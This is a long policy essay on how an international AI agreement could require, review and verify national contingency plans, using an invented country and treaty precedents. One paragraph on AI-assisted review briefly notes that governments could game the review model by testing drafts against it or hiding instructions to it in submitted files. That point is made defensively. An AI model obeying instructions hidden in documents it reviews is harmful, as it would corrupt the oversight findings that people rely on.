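Treaties usually deal with poverty by weakening the duty and promising help. The phrase "subject to the availability of resources" weakens the duty so much that almost any government could use it as an excuse. The Paris reporting rules are better because a developing country that cannot meet a requirement must name it, explain what it lacks and estimate when it will improve. The least developed countries and small island states have more freedom. An AI report form could use the same rule, so that countries that fall short would list what they need.

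Promises of help depend on funding. Parties to the oil convention agree to support others that ask for training and equipment, but the IMO's help depends on "the availability of adequate resources". The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request assistance if someone uses or threatens to use chemical weapons against it. At the end of 2025, the voluntary fund for this assistance held about 1.7 million euros, or less than 9,000 euros per member. Practical training has gone better, with the OPCW and its partners holding 55 training events in 2025 for more than 1,100 people, including firefighters and hospital staff.

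Helping poorer states write AI plans would be cheap. If a first plan took five officials a year to write, at 40,000 dollars each, 60 states would need 12 million dollars in total. Under the climate treaties, an international fund already pays the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports. Small neighbouring states could save money by sharing technical staff or submitting a joint emergency section, much as the oil convention lets states build up equipment and hold exercises together.

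Carrying out the plans would cost far more than writing them. A government might need only a few months of help to design an unemployment payment it could never afford, and a good report form would show that. The Pandemic Agreement's financial mechanism is to analyse needs and gaps and draw up a funding strategy every five years. A review body for AI could add up the cost of the unfunded measures in all the reports each year, so that donors would at least know the total.

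### When a report does not arrive

The OPCW has repeatedly sent reminders about Article X reports, both to all members together and to individual states, but most members still do not file every year. The convention takes away the vote of any member that is two years behind on its financial contributions. It has no such rule for members that miss reports.

The parties to the Pandemic Agreement plan a mechanism to help states comply. It must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive", and it can only make non-binding recommendations. The Paris Agreement has a similar committee, which also takes up a case automatically when a party has not filed its climate plan, so no other government has to complain and risk a diplomatic quarrel. The committee can talk with the late government, help it find money and publicly record that the plan is missing, but it cannot penalise anyone.

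Reporting has been much better under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, with nearly every party filing its yearly figures. The parties discuss late reporters by name, and developing countries had to report their use of the controlled chemicals to benefit from later deadlines and international funding. The figures are also much easier to produce than a contingency plan, so an AI agreement would probably not achieve quite the same record.

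An AI agreement could combine these methods. The review body would publish a list of missing reports the day after the deadline and offer help within 30 days. After 90 days the case would go automatically to the signatories' next meeting, where the government would have to explain the delay. After a year the state would lose its vote on the review body's budget and appointments until it filed. It should still receive warnings about dangerous AI systems, because cutting it off would also endanger its neighbours.

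Under Article X, the 17 states without protective measures complied by reporting that they had none. In an AI agreement, a state that reports having no plan should likewise be treated as having submitted its report, so that governments have no reason to hide the lack of a plan. The state would still be obliged to produce one and should have to give a date for it.

Put together, these choices could produce a short article like this:

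1. Each signatory shall adopt a domestic plan and an international plan that cover every planning situation in Annex A.
2. Each signatory shall submit both plans in the form in Annex B within twelve months of joining, and shall update them every year at least eight weeks before the annual meeting.
3. The review body shall publish the public part of each report within 14 days.
4. Each signatory shall complete the preparations in its plans by the dates it has given, and shall rehearse at least one planning situation a year.
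5. A signatory that intends to depart from its international plan shall first notify the others. In an emergency it shall notify them within 24 hours.
6. A signatory that cannot complete part of the form shall state what it lacks and when it expects to finish. The review body shall offer help.

### The form

The form in the table has nine fields. The right-hand column contains sample entries from Lorvia, an invented country with 5 million workers who earn 20,000 a year on average. Lorvia has no frontier AI company. It sells office services abroad and hosts one large data centre for a foreign firm.

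| Field | What the state enters | Part of Lorvia's report for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible authority | The office in charge, a contact who answers at any hour, and who may request foreign help | National Resilience Office, under the prime minister; duty officer's number; the foreign minister may request help |
| 2. Planning situations | Its timing assumptions for each required situation, and any situations it adds | All four required situations, plus the sudden loss of the foreign AI that runs its tax office |
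| 3. Triggers and data sources | Indicator, threshold, source, and delay before the figures arrive | Total real wages at least 3% below the same quarter of 2026; payroll returns; 20 days |
| 4. Measures and legal basis | The action, who orders it, and the law that allows it | Extend unemployment benefit from 6 to 12 months; labour minister; Employment Act, section 14 |
| 5. Budget and start time | Cost, source of the money, and days from trigger to effect | 500 million per 100,000 claimants; reserve fund of 1.2 billion; 10 days |
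| 6. Exercises held | Date, situation, faults found, and a deadline for fixing each | March, fast race: nobody could reach the data centre's night manager; new contact list by May |
| 7. Conduct toward other states | Promises on coercion, secret projects, access, warnings and gains, with any conditions | Will warn all signatories within 6 hours of learning of a dangerous incident; will report large foreign training runs on its soil |
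| 8. Changes since the last report | Old entry, new entry and reason | Lowered the wage threshold from 5% to 3%, because 5% would have delayed payments too long |
| 9. Confidential annexes | Heading, reason for withholding, office that holds it, and review date | Hospitals with weak backup power; useful to an attacker; resilience office; March 2030 |

Field 1 closely follows the oil convention, which requires three appointments that are just as necessary for AI. The review body should test the contact number at an unannounced hour, because listing a number that nobody answers at night is worse than leaving the entry blank.

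In field 4, a government should be able to enter "no legal basis yet" with a date for the missing law. Many governments would have to enter this for an order to shut down a data centre. If the form accepted only measures that were already lawful, officials might leave out shutdowns, and the report would look complete even though it didn't deal with a fast AI emergency.

Field 5 should count the days from when the trigger is met, not from when ministers decide to act. A ministry may be able to send payments within ten days of a decision but need two months to decide. If a measure depends on a foreign company, such as a chip supplier or data centre owner, the field should also state whether that company has agreed to help.

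Field 7 will be filled in with words more than numbers, and governments will be more tempted to write pleasant generalities there than in any other field. Each promise should therefore have its own line, with the condition, the deadline and the evidence that would show a breach. A state may decline to make a promise on one of the five subjects, but it should have to enter "no commitment" so that other governments know the omission was deliberate.

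Field 8 saves readers from comparing two long documents to find what changed. An AI system could do that within seconds, but only the government can give the reasons for the changes. For example, a state that raised the threshold for payments from 3% to 8% just before an election would have to explain why.

The review body should collect the entries in a database as well as a document, with each threshold, cost and start time in its own field. It could then quickly list every signatory that needs more than 90 days to start emergency payments, or every state that relies on the same foreign data centre. Limiting the free text to about 40 pages would stop governments from hiding a weak plan in background material.

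### A vague answer and a usable one

Lorvia's labour ministry might have preferred to enter this in field 3:

> The government continuously monitors the effects of AI on employment and will take timely and proportionate measures if significant disruption occurs.

A government with no plan at all could write that sentence truthfully. It names no indicator, and two honest officials could disagree for months about whether disruption was "significant". A usable answer to the same field would be:

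> Total wages, adjusted for inflation, are at least 3% lower than in the same quarter of 2026. The source is employers' payroll returns, which the tax office publishes 20 days after each quarter. The chief statistician announces when the trigger is met.

With this answer and the entries in fields 4 and 5, anyone can check whether the extended benefit would arrive in time. Suppose many people lose their jobs on the first day of a quarter. The quarter lasts about 91 days, the figures take another 20 and the payments another 10, so the extension starts on day 121. Ordinary benefits last six months, or about 182 days, which leaves Lorvia 61 days to spare.

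If wages fall more slowly and reach the threshold only in the next quarter, the extension starts on day 212. People who lost their jobs on the first day would then have no benefits for a month. Lorvia could fix this by using monthly payroll figures, or by allowing short advance payments to people whose benefits are about to end. At 5,000 per person for the extra six months, the reserve fund can support at most 240,000 people, or 4.8% of the workforce.

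A specific trigger gives critics at home and abroad much more to attack than a vague one, so ministries will often choose the vague one. The report form could prevent some of this if its software rejected any trigger that lacked a number, a unit, a source or a publication delay, just as tax software rejects a return without an income figure. Reviewers would still have to check whether the numbers were true, but they would no longer have to ask 100 governments what they meant by "significant".

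## Checking whether reports are true and plans would work

Software can reject a trigger that lacks a number, but it can't tell whether the number is honest, and an honest plan can still fail. A review body therefore has four separate things to find out about each report:

| Question | Evidence | Who can gather it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government file it? | A dated submission | A clerk |
| Is it complete? | A proper answer in every field, for every planning situation | Software, then a reviewer |
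| Is it true? | Laws, accounts, statistics, visits, and accounts from people outside the government | Reviewers, auditors, journalists, trade unions, other states |
| Would the plan work? | Unannounced tests, exercises and records of past crises | Reviewers, if the government cooperates |

Answers further down the table are more valuable but harder to get. Finke describes this trade-off for relaxation conditions in general. A good condition should show accurately whether the risk has fallen, and everyone should be able to agree on whether a state has met it, but these aims usually conflict. Finke rates progress in preparedness "high" for accuracy and "medium" for verifiability. A condition that required only a filed report would be far easier to verify but would show almost nothing about risk.

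According to *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020), 85 of 227 arms control agreements have no monitoring stronger than self-reporting. Inspectors who verify limits on AI training need other methods, but checks on contingency plans can draw on several systems already in use.

### Health: governments that score themselves

Under the International Health Regulations, nearly every country must be able to detect dangerous outbreaks and respond to them. Each government scores itself from 1 to 5 on 35 indicators every year and sends the results to the WHO. At first, nobody outside a country's own government checked its scores. In 2014, while Ebola was spreading in West Africa, a WHO review committee recommended adding outside evaluation, and the Joint External Evaluation began in 2016.

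A country that volunteers for an evaluation first scores itself in 19 areas, such as laboratories and vaccination. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week, questions officials, and agrees on final scores with them. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reported that 96 countries had taken part by then.

The visitors can't come uninvited, and the WHO can't penalise a country for a low score. This makes it easier for officials to be frank, but a government with something to hide can choose not to invite anyone. The agreed scores are also partly negotiated. An AI agreement could keep both the self-assessment and the visit, but should make the visit compulsory and let the visitors publish their own findings if they disagree with the government.

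### Energy: measures that members have to rehearse

The International Energy Agency comes closest to a treaty system of contingency plans with triggers. Oil-importing countries founded it in 1974, after Arab producers cut supplies. Each member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports and have measures ready to reduce consumption, such as lower speed limits. Under the founding treaty, if the group loses 7% of its supply, members must cut consumption by 7% and share the remaining oil.

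About every five years, a team from the agency and other member countries reviews each country's arrangements. The government answers a long questionnaire, the team visits, and all the members discuss the team's report. The agency also runs exercises in which officials respond to an invented disruption.

Members have used these preparations in real crises. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they agreed to release about 180 million barrels from their stocks. The agency publishes the size of each country's stocks, so compliance is easy to check. Australia's stocks fell below the required 90 days in 2012 and stayed there for more than a decade, but the agency had no penalty to impose.

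The trigger for sharing oil worked less well than the stocks. Oil prices more than doubled after the 1979 Iranian revolution, but the sharing system did not start because the shortage stayed below the 7% threshold. Members later added a more flexible procedure with no fixed threshold. Reviewers of AI plans should therefore ask what a government would do if an indicator stayed just below its trigger while the damage continued.

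### Financial crime: laws and their effects

A country can pass good laws and then not use them, so the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, gives each country two sets of ratings. Assessors from other countries compare the laws with 40 recommendations. They also visit for about two weeks to judge 11 practical outcomes, such as whether courts convict money launderers and confiscate the money. They ask for case files and statistics, and they interview banks as well as officials.

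The two sets of ratings differ widely. In 2022 the task force reported that 76% of countries had put its recommendations into law satisfactorily, up from 36% in 2012. About half of the 120 countries it had assessed had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were doing so effectively. A review of AI plans that covered only the laws could likewise overstate how well prepared countries are.

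The task force can't fine anyone, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses and a shorter list of more dangerous cases. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on the grey list reduces the flow of capital into a country by 7.6% of its annual output on average. The list has this effect because banks and investors react to it, so a list of weak AI plans would need similar support, for example from chip suppliers that treated listed countries more cautiously. An AI list would also put the least pressure on the United States and China, whose plans matter most.

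### Banks: plans that regulators can reject

American bank regulators have the strongest power over a plan. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banks to file "living wills", plans for going through bankruptcy without damaging the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can jointly declare a plan not credible and set a deadline for fixing it. If the bank misses the deadline, they can restrict its growth or make it hold more capital. If it still hasn't fixed the plan two years later, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

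In August 2014 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve criticised the plans of 11 large banks. The banks had made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and other regulators would behave in a crisis, and had not made the structural changes needed for an orderly bankruptcy. The FDIC found all 11 plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so the banks avoided the formal consequences.

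In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Four of the five had fixed the faults by December. Wells Fargo had not, and the agencies barred it from setting up foreign banking units or buying non-bank companies until it did. It satisfied the agencies in April 2017.

The banks improved their plans once rejection had consequences and the agencies had told them the specific faults. The outcome in 2014 shows the risk of requiring joint decisions. If Washington and Beijing both had to agree before a review body could reject a plan, most bad plans would get through. Even a plan that regulators accept may go unused. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up but arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

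### Do preparedness scores predict anything?

Covid gave researchers a rare chance to compare countries' preparedness scores with what happened in a real pandemic. The best-known scores are in the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published in October 2019, just before the pandemic began. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

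In an early test, Haider and colleagues compared the scores with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For the external evaluation scores, the correlation was 0.37. When the researchers included other factors, neither score predicted deaths, but the share of people aged 65 or over did. Each additional percentage point was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

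Countries with high scores didn't detect cases much faster either. Among countries that had found a case by 20 February 2020, the group rated best prepared took a median of 26 days from the end of December and the group rated least prepared took 27, although the least-prepared group contained only two countries. The number of air travellers from infected Chinese cities explained far more of the difference in detection times.

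Some of this was a problem with the data. Countries with good laboratories count more of their dead, and rich countries have more old people. Six months was also too soon to judge. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt 2022) compared scores with death rates in Britain and the larger countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55).

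*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) corrected for both age and under-reporting in 183 countries. It divided each country's estimated excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if Covid had killed people of each age at the American rate. A country with 15,000 excess deaths and 10,000 expected ones would get a ratio of 1.5.

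The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure. Among countries with the same income per person, a score five points higher was associated with an excess-death ratio about 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

This result is less solid than it looks, because the relation disappeared when the researchers replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those of the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on officially reported Covid deaths. Some of the researchers were also evaluating their employer's index, since they worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the GHS Index website.

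Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a similar relation across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. It weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the index mostly reflects broader strengths that come with economic development. The groups were small, which would also make a real effect harder to detect.

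For AI plans, the separate parts of the index are more interesting than the total. When Ledesma and colleagues held income constant, they found no clear relation between deaths and either having or exercising a national emergency plan. A broader measure of emergency planning had a small relation to deaths, while general government effectiveness had one of the strongest. The United States had the highest total score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower ratio of deaths.

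Plans may still help. The researchers tested 57 measures and set a strict standard for each, so they could have missed a modest benefit. But a single score for each country's AI plan would probably mainly reflect how rich and well governed the country is. The review body should instead publish a separate result for each thing it has tested, such as how many days an office needed to pay 100,000 claims. It should also have reviewers write down their predictions before each exercise, since the accuracy of those predictions would show how far to trust their judgement of plans that nobody can test.

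### Does reporting change what governments do?

Reports could be useful even if they are poor evidence, because writing and defending them might improve a government's conduct. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons looked for this effect under the United Nations treaty against torture in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019). Governments that have joined the treaty report to a committee of experts, who question them and make recommendations. The study covers 154 countries between 1988 and 2014.

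Governments partly choose whether to report, so better results after a review could reflect good intentions rather than the review itself. Creamer and Simmons first estimated each country's chance of having a review in a given year, based on its wealth, institutions and previous record. They then gave more weight to unlikely cases, such as a review of a country that rarely reports. Finally, they compared how well governments protected people from torture and similar abuses two years later.

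A single review made almost no difference, but each additional one was associated with an improvement of 0.235 standard deviations. Argentina improved by about as much (0.267) between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the police and army. The finding would lose its statistical significance if countries that went through reviews had a hidden advantage of about 0.1 standard deviations. Such an advantage is less likely because the countries that never reported started out with better records than the others.

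Creamer and Simmons later described several ways reviews could have this effect. Officials learn about their own prisons when they collect the data, experts persuade some of them, and regional courts cite the committees' findings. Campaigners use the reviews to pressure governments, and members of Argentina's parliament quoted the torture committee when they called for prison reform. Campaigners also submit "shadow reports", which the committee can compare with the official account.

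Outside information can expose violations that a government has hidden. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Trade unions, hospital managers and AI company employees should likewise be able to send a review body their own accounts of their country's plan.

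The comparison with human rights has limits. Some torture victims can already describe what was done to them, but a bad contingency plan may harm nobody until an emergency. Creamer and Simmons found that autocracies often whitewash their reports and that repression makes it hard for citizens to use the reports. A Chinese trade union is unlikely to submit a shadow report on China's plan, so reviewers of that plan would depend more on visits and tests.

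### Plans that only reassure

Some critics of human rights reporting call it "ritualism", because officials can follow the procedure faithfully and forget its purpose. The sociologist Lee Clarke criticised contingency plans more harshly in *Mission Improbable* (1999), arguing that organisations write "fantasy documents" for disasters they cannot control, and that these plans mainly serve to convince the public that someone is in charge.

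One of Clarke's cases is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Alyeska, the pipeline company responsible for the first response, had promised in its plan to have equipment at a spill within about five hours, but it took about fourteen. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, journalists found that BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which American regulators had approved, mentioned walruses, which do not live there, and named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005.

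Those regulators could have discovered the expert's death with one phone call, but only a full-scale, unannounced exercise would have revealed Alyeska's weakness. Governments that want to loosen the limits on AI will be especially tempted to write such plans, and Finke expects groups with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition, whatever its purpose.

### Checking Lorvia's report

Lorvia, the invented country from the sample report form, files on time. The software finds an entry in every field, but a reviewer notices that the government lists no order for shutting down its one large data centre, even though it would need one in a fast race. Lorvia completes its report by adding "no legal basis yet" and a date for the missing law.

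Reviewers then compare the entries with public records. They read section 14 of the Employment Act and confirm that the labour minister can extend unemployment benefits. The reserve fund does contain 1.2 billion, but the government has already promised 500 million of it for flood repairs. The tax office is supposed to publish payroll figures after 20 days, but has taken 34 on average over the past two years. The ministry may have copied the official target without checking it, so the error is not necessarily a lie.

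To see whether the plan would work, the reviewers send the benefits office 100,000 invented claims. The office can process 4,000 a day, so it needs 25 days to pay everyone, not the ten in the report. Together, the checks change the plan considerably:

| | In Lorvia's report | After the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll figures arrive after | 20 days | 34 days |
| Last of 100,000 claimants paid after | 10 days | 25 days |
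| People the reserve fund can support | 240,000 | 140,000 |
| Longest gap in benefits if wages fall slowly | 30 days | 59 days |

The reviewers needed an exercise only to test the processing speed. They found the other problems with a few days' work on public documents. Lorvia could shorten the gap by hiring temporary staff, and reviewers should repeat the test afterward.

To test the emergency section, a reviewer calls the duty officer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and gets a prompt answer. The duty officer then calls the data centre's night manager, who says that only the owner's head office abroad can authorise a shutdown. Lorvia had assumed that the company would obey, just as the American banks had assumed that their customers would stay calm. Lorvia needs a contract or a law that settles who can order a shutdown, followed by a drill in which the manager disconnects one test machine.

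These checks can establish whether Lorvia is able to carry out its plan, but not whether ministers will choose to. For instance, a government might hesitate to spend the reserve fund just before an election. This problem is smaller when payments start automatically by law, and reviewers should note which measures still depend on a political decision.

### Why the international plan is hardest to check

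Most of an international plan consists of promises about how a state will use power it doesn't yet have. Reviewers can't test these promises by giving a government a decisive lead in AI and watching what it does, the way they can test a benefits office by sending it made-up claims. If a state planned to break its promises, any direct evidence of that would be among its most closely guarded secrets.

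The promise to warn other states is the main exception. The review body can send a state an invented incident and time how long the warning takes to reach every signatory. For the other promises, reviewers have to look at whether the state is spending money, passing laws and placing equipment as it would if it meant what it said:

| Promise | Evidence that would support it | How it could mislead |
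|---|---|---|
| No AI attacks on nuclear forces or civilian infrastructure | Published orders and training that rule them out | Cyber units can prepare cheaply and in secret |
| Ask for an explanation before suspending limits on AI | A budget and trained staff for inspections | The state may also be preparing a large training run |
| Twelve months' notice before cutting off customers | A law that binds AI companies, and local copies already running abroad | The law may contain a broad exception for emergencies |
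| Warn other states within six hours | Response times in drills and real incidents | Nobody counts incidents that the state has hidden |
| Share the gains from AI | Money already in a fund that the state cannot take back | A later parliament can stop further payments |

A state's past conduct is also useful evidence of whether it will keep a promise, especially its conduct when keeping one was inconvenient. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and Ukrainian users lost access to some commercial satellite images received through a US government programme. A foreign hospital considering an American promise of twelve months' notice would have reason to ask for a local copy as well. Past conduct is a weaker guide after a change of government, and some states have no record because they have never had anything others depended on.

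Several weak signs together can be fairly strong evidence. The rival in the earlier example sees a 40% chance of coercion by the leading state. A coercive state would be half as likely as a peaceful one to pass a binding law on notice, and half as likely to let customers run local copies. If the leading state does both, and the two signs are independent, the odds of coercion fall from 40:60 to 10:60, a chance of about 14%. The signs may not be independent, since a government that wanted to deceive its rival could do both. Allowing local copies would be better evidence than passing the law, because a deceptive government would give up more by doing it.

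For each promise a government makes, the review body could report whether the public evidence is consistent with the promise, contradicts it or is missing. Other states could then draw their own conclusions. The review body should not try to rate a government's sincerity, because it would be guessing and would offend governments whose cooperation it needs.

### Who could sit on the review body

Existing treaty bodies mostly give seats to governments. According to Wasil and colleagues, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has 35 member states. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has an elected council of 41 states. Under the START treaties on nuclear weapons, American and Russian officials met in a joint commission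 and decided by consensus.

Members of human rights committees are supposed to serve as independent experts, but Creamer and Simmons report that almost half of the elected members in 2000 had been government employees. Members are unpaid and overworked, and they sometimes take more than a year to respond to a report, which would be too slow to be useful for AI plans.

Governments have the authority to act on an unfavourable report, but they also trade favours. Independent experts are more likely to report unwelcome findings but can't make anyone respond to them. An AI agreement should therefore have a paid panel of perhaps 15 experts establish and publish the facts, and a council of states decide what follows. The panel would need people who have run benefits offices, power grids and hospitals as well as people who understand AI. Panel members should not review their own countries.

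The council could reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI and those that control the chip supply, and fill the rest by region. It should not be able to change the panel's findings, and no state should vote on its own case. Requiring consensus would be a mistake because a single member could block a decision, a problem American bank regulators ran into in 2014. Wasil and colleagues give another example, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, in which critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists by itself.

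AI company employees know things nobody else on the panel would, but their employers may profit from a favourable review. The panel could question these employees and use their technical help without giving them a vote. Former employees could join two years after leaving if they had sold their shares.

Experts and governments will sometimes weigh dangers differently. Finke points out that a signatory might worry more about unemployment than a council of experts does, or less about AI systems escaping control, and would then resent the council's judgement of the overall risk. The panel can avoid some of these disputes by answering narrow questions that don't depend on views about superintelligence, such as whether Lorvia can pay 100,000 people within ten days.

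The reviews would be affordable. If five reviewers spent five weeks on each state, including a one-week visit, covering 100 states every two years would take 1,250 weeks of work a year, or about 28 full-time reviewers. Creamer and Simmons advise against long gaps between reviews, because governments and the public lose interest, so the panel should still check documents every year. They also want governments to send fewer diplomats to review meetings and to include the officials who do the work. For an AI plan, that would mean sending the head of the benefits office and the engineer who would disconnect the data centre.

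### Using AI to read the reports

AI systems could do much of the document checking. They can translate a report, compare every figure with published accounts, and find places where two countries' plans conflict. Checking every claim matters because a sample can miss the false ones. Suppose a report makes 100 factual claims, five of them false. A reviewer who checks ten at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one false claim, and one who checks 30 has an 84% chance. An AI system could compare all 100 with public sources within minutes, leaving people to visit the sites and investigate the discrepancies.

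Governments will use AI too, and a ministry with no real plan could have a model write 40 pages of specific, consistent and invented detail, so polished writing would no longer be a sign of serious work. The ministry could also test drafts against the review body's model until one passed, or hide instructions to that model in the file. Reviewers should convert every report to plain text before a model reads it and keep changing which claims they check in person. Confidential annexes should stay on machines with no outside connection.

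The choice of model would be political, because neither Washington nor Beijing would trust a review by the other country's AI. The panel could run one American and one Chinese model on the same public documents and have people examine every point where the models disagree. Models trained on similar text may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Reviewers should not let an AI system decide whether a plan would work. The agreement exists because governments are not yet sure they can trust advanced AI, and a favourable verdict could help loosen the limits on such systems. A named person should sign every finding, after repeating enough of the checks by hand to defend it to the government concerned.

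## Making looser AI limits depend on the reports

A review panel may find that a benefits office is too slow, or that nobody has the power to shut down a data centre, but it can do little more than publish its findings. A relaxation condition would also keep the cap on training compute unchanged until every signatory had submitted its report, which would give governments that want a higher cap a strong reason to plan. But any one government could keep the cap in place by filing nothing, and a government could meet the condition with an empty plan.

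### Finke's four criteria

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, and it must withstand pressure from companies that want a higher cap and from anyone who wants to keep limits that are no longer useful. Verifiability means that everyone can agree on whether states have met the condition. Preserving sovereignty matters because governments will probably change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and one that feels trapped may break the agreement. Precedent matters because governments trust arrangements that have worked before.

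Finke suggests that signatories would care most about accuracy, then sovereignty, then verifiability, and least about precedent. This order depends on the assumption that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that frightened will accept intrusive or untested rules, just as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted international inspectors. They also expect large economic gains from AI, so they want to know as soon as it is safe to pursue them. Less frightened governments would give more weight to sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

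The table shows Finke's grades for four conditions, with the criteria in that order. Finke does not grade a simple duty to file plans, so the last row applies the same criteria to it.

| Condition for a higher cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
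| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Every signatory files its plans | Low | Medium | High | Low to medium |

It is easy to check that 33 reports have arrived, but their arrival is very weak evidence that AI has become less dangerous. Each government would write its own plan, which protects its sovereignty, but it would have to wait for all the others before the limits were loosened. The best precedent is a debt relief scheme with mixed results.

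On these grades, filing plans scores no better than a fixed date on any criterion, and worse on precedent. But Finke's criteria only measure how well a condition detects that the world has become safer. They don't measure whether the condition itself makes the world safer, which a duty to plan might do and a date cannot.

A fixed date also lets AI developers and lobbyists plan around it. Finke imagines that the signatories would meet when the limits expire and vote on an extension. Developers who expected the vote to fail could use the last months to prepare for much larger training runs, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. A reporting condition would reduce this problem only slightly, because companies could watch the last few reports come in and prepare in the same way.

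A council of AI safety experts could judge risk more accurately. Finke considers asking it a broad question, such as how the limits affect the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. He also considers having it work through an agreed list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Either way, the experts would know whether a model can escape control, but they probably couldn't tell whether a country such as Portugal can pay unemployment benefits. A higher cap should therefore require both the experts' approval and the national contingency plans.

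### The veto problem

Finke assumes the signatories are China and the 32 members of NATO. Suppose each is 95% likely to file on time, whatever the others do. The chance that all 33 do so is 0.95³³, or 18%. For that chance to reach 90%, each state would have to be 99.7% likely to file on time. If the rule required only 30 of the 33 reports, the chance of meeting it on time would be 92%.

Ordinary lateness would be tolerable even if all 33 states had to file. If half of the missing states filed in each following quarter, the chance of a complete set would reach 66% six months after the deadline and 90% after a year. Twenty-three NATO members also belong to the European Union, and if they submitted a joint report, only 11 reports would be due and the chance of all arriving on time would be 57%. But if the joint report were late, 23 states would be missing at once, and even the 30-of-33 rule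 would not be met.

The calculation fails when states are late on purpose. A country with many office workers might like the cap because it slows automation. A state that is behind in AI might want time to catch up, and another might want something unrelated to AI. Each could finish its report, withhold it and wait for an offer. Its bargaining position would improve as the other reports came in, because eventually only its own would be missing.

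Members of NATO have done this to each other. Sweden and Finland applied to join in May 2022, and every existing member had to approve. Finland joined in April 2023, but Sweden had to wait until March 2024, a delay that the German Marshall Fund's *A Strengthened Northern Flank* called "political hostage-taking". Turkey objected that Sweden was doing too little about Kurdish groups that Turkey regards as terrorists (Fortune, 2024), and its parliament delayed approving Sweden's membership for more than a year and a half (AP, 2024). After it did, the United States quickly approved the sale of $23 billion in F-16 warplanes to Turkey (*Sweden finally joins Nato, ending non-alignment, in Ukraine war shadow*). Hungary voted to approve Sweden's membership three days after agreeing to buy four Swedish fighter jets (Eurasia Review, *Sweden Ready To Enter NATO, Clears Last Hungarian Hurdle*).

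Turkey and Hungary would both be signatories in Finke's scenario. Two deliberate hold-outs would use up most of the margin in a 30-of-33 rule:

| States holding out on purpose | All 33 must file | 30 must file | 28 must file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| One | 0% | 79% | 98% |
| Two | 0% | 54% | 93% |
| Three | 0% | 21% | 81% |

The table gives the chance that enough reports arrive on time if every other state is 95% reliable. Requiring 28 reports looks much safer. It also gives states less reason to hold out, since a state gains nothing by withholding a report that the others don't need.

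Blocking a higher cap would not stop AI from improving. Suppose the delay lasted about 22 months, as Sweden's did. If training efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model trained at the unchanged cap after that delay would match one trained at the start with about 7.5 times as much compute. A state that held out to keep AI weak would therefore get less than it hoped for, unless the agreement also restricted research.

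### Plans written to get the reward

The opposite failure is that everyone files promptly but the plans are worthless. Something like this happened with debt relief. From 1999 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) required poor countries to write a national strategy for reducing poverty before they could have debts cancelled. The IMF and World Bank's *Review of the Poverty Reduction Strategy Paper (PRSP) Approach* (2002) reported that one of the most common criticisms was that governments wrote their strategies too quickly and quality suffered. The United Nations (2001) examined nine of the strategies and found that most of the countries had broad economic goals inconsistent with their goals for reducing poverty. It attributed this partly to the wish to grant relief quickly.

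The World Bank Operations Evaluation Department's *OED Review of the Poverty Reduction Strategy Process* (2004) concluded that countries had focused more on completing the documents, which gave them access to money, than on improving how they planned and carried out policy. The process had no intermediate milestones, which made a country's progress hard to judge. It did lead countries to focus more on poverty in their national strategies, but it added most where the government already led well. Some of those involved also felt that "Washington signing off" undermined a strategy that was supposed to belong to the country. A body that approved AI plans could cause the same resentment.

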